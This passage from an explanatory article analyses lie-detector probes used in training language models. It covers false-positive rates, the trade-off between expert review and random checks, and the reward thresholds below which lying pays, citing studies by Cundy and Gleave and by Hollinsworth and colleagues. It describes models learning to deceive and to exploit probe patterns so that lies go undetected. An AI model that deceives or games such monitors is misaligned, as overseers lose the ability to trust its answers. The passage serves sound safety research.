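Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are lies. A probe that catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of truths sends about 55 answers to the experts. The 90/30 detector sends 330. With that much expert time, the developer could instead check a third of all answers at random, which by the benchmark above is about the rate at which lying stops benefiting the model. Random checks would also leave the model no pattern to exploit, provided the experts judged correctly.

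A probe with fewer false alarms can save much expert work when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave describe a case with 120,000 answers, 10% of them lies, and a probe that catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of truths. The developer needs 18,000 expert labels, including those used to train the probe. If the experts spent the same time checking answers at random, they would cover only 15% of them, and the model would receive an average reward of 1.55 for a lie, well above the reward for the truth.

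False alarms also increased when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some probes on answers written by other AI models, then used them to check answers written by the model they were training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a high β, these probes flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the probe on the model's own answers as well kept the false positive rate much lower.

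Some false alarms may arise because a probe has learned to detect something that merely tends to accompany lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined a probe trained on Cundy and Gleave's dataset. It detected falsehoods that a model told while playing a character, such as a flat-earther, with an AUC of about 0.90. On simple questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, the AUC fell to 0.03, meaning the probe almost always rated the correct answer as more suspicious. Few real questions force such a choice, but the result shows how a probe could flag honest answers when a model has to disregard an instruction to give them.

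Unfamiliar data can lower β too. The 9% and 2% detection rates for spontaneous lies from two Llama models are far below one-third. With a probe that weak, a model would gain on average from telling such lies, even if training did not select for the ones the probe missed.

### Rejecting flagged answers without expert review

A developer could save still more by trusting the probe completely once experts have helped train it. In a variant that both studies tested, every flagged answer gets a reward of −1 without expert review. Cundy and Gleave calculate that this would save 48,600 expert reviews with 60,000 pairs of answers, a β of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

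The drawback is that false alarms now penalise honesty. If α is the false positive rate, a truthful answer earns 1 − 2α on average, so lying pays when

β < (1 + 2α)/3

This benchmark is 34% when α is 1%, 53% when α is 30%, and 67% when α is 50%. Like the earlier benchmark, it assumes that the model can't learn which answers will set off the alarm. False alarms may make that easier to learn, because they give the reward model examples of truthful answers that the probe flags. With enough false alarms, training could also change how an honest model tells the truth.

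In Cundy and Gleave's first tests, this variant worked about as well as expert review when β was between 50% and 90%, and most models were honest when β was above 80%. Lying increased again between 90% and 100%, where false alarms became common. They thought the false alarms might have revealed too much about the probe, but the increase came largely from one model at a β of 95%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find the same increase. With or without expert review, undetected deception in their main comparison was roughly 10% to 20% once β reached 0.9, though the results varied more at lower values. The variant still worked when they trained the probe on different data and the probe flagged about half of an 8-billion-parameter model's truthful answers. This is less surprising under the benchmark, where, with a β of 99% and an α of 50%, the truth earns 0 on average and a lie earns −0.97.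 Another possible reason, which Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that plainly honest answers may set off fewer false alarms than ambiguous ones, so rejecting flagged answers pushes the model towards plain honesty.

These experiments were a favourable test for the variant, because every comparison was between a truthful answer and a lie. In ordinary training, labellers also choose between two honest answers, one of which may be more useful. If the probe wrongly flagged the more useful answer, the model would learn to give the worse one, and a measure of undetected deception would not show it.
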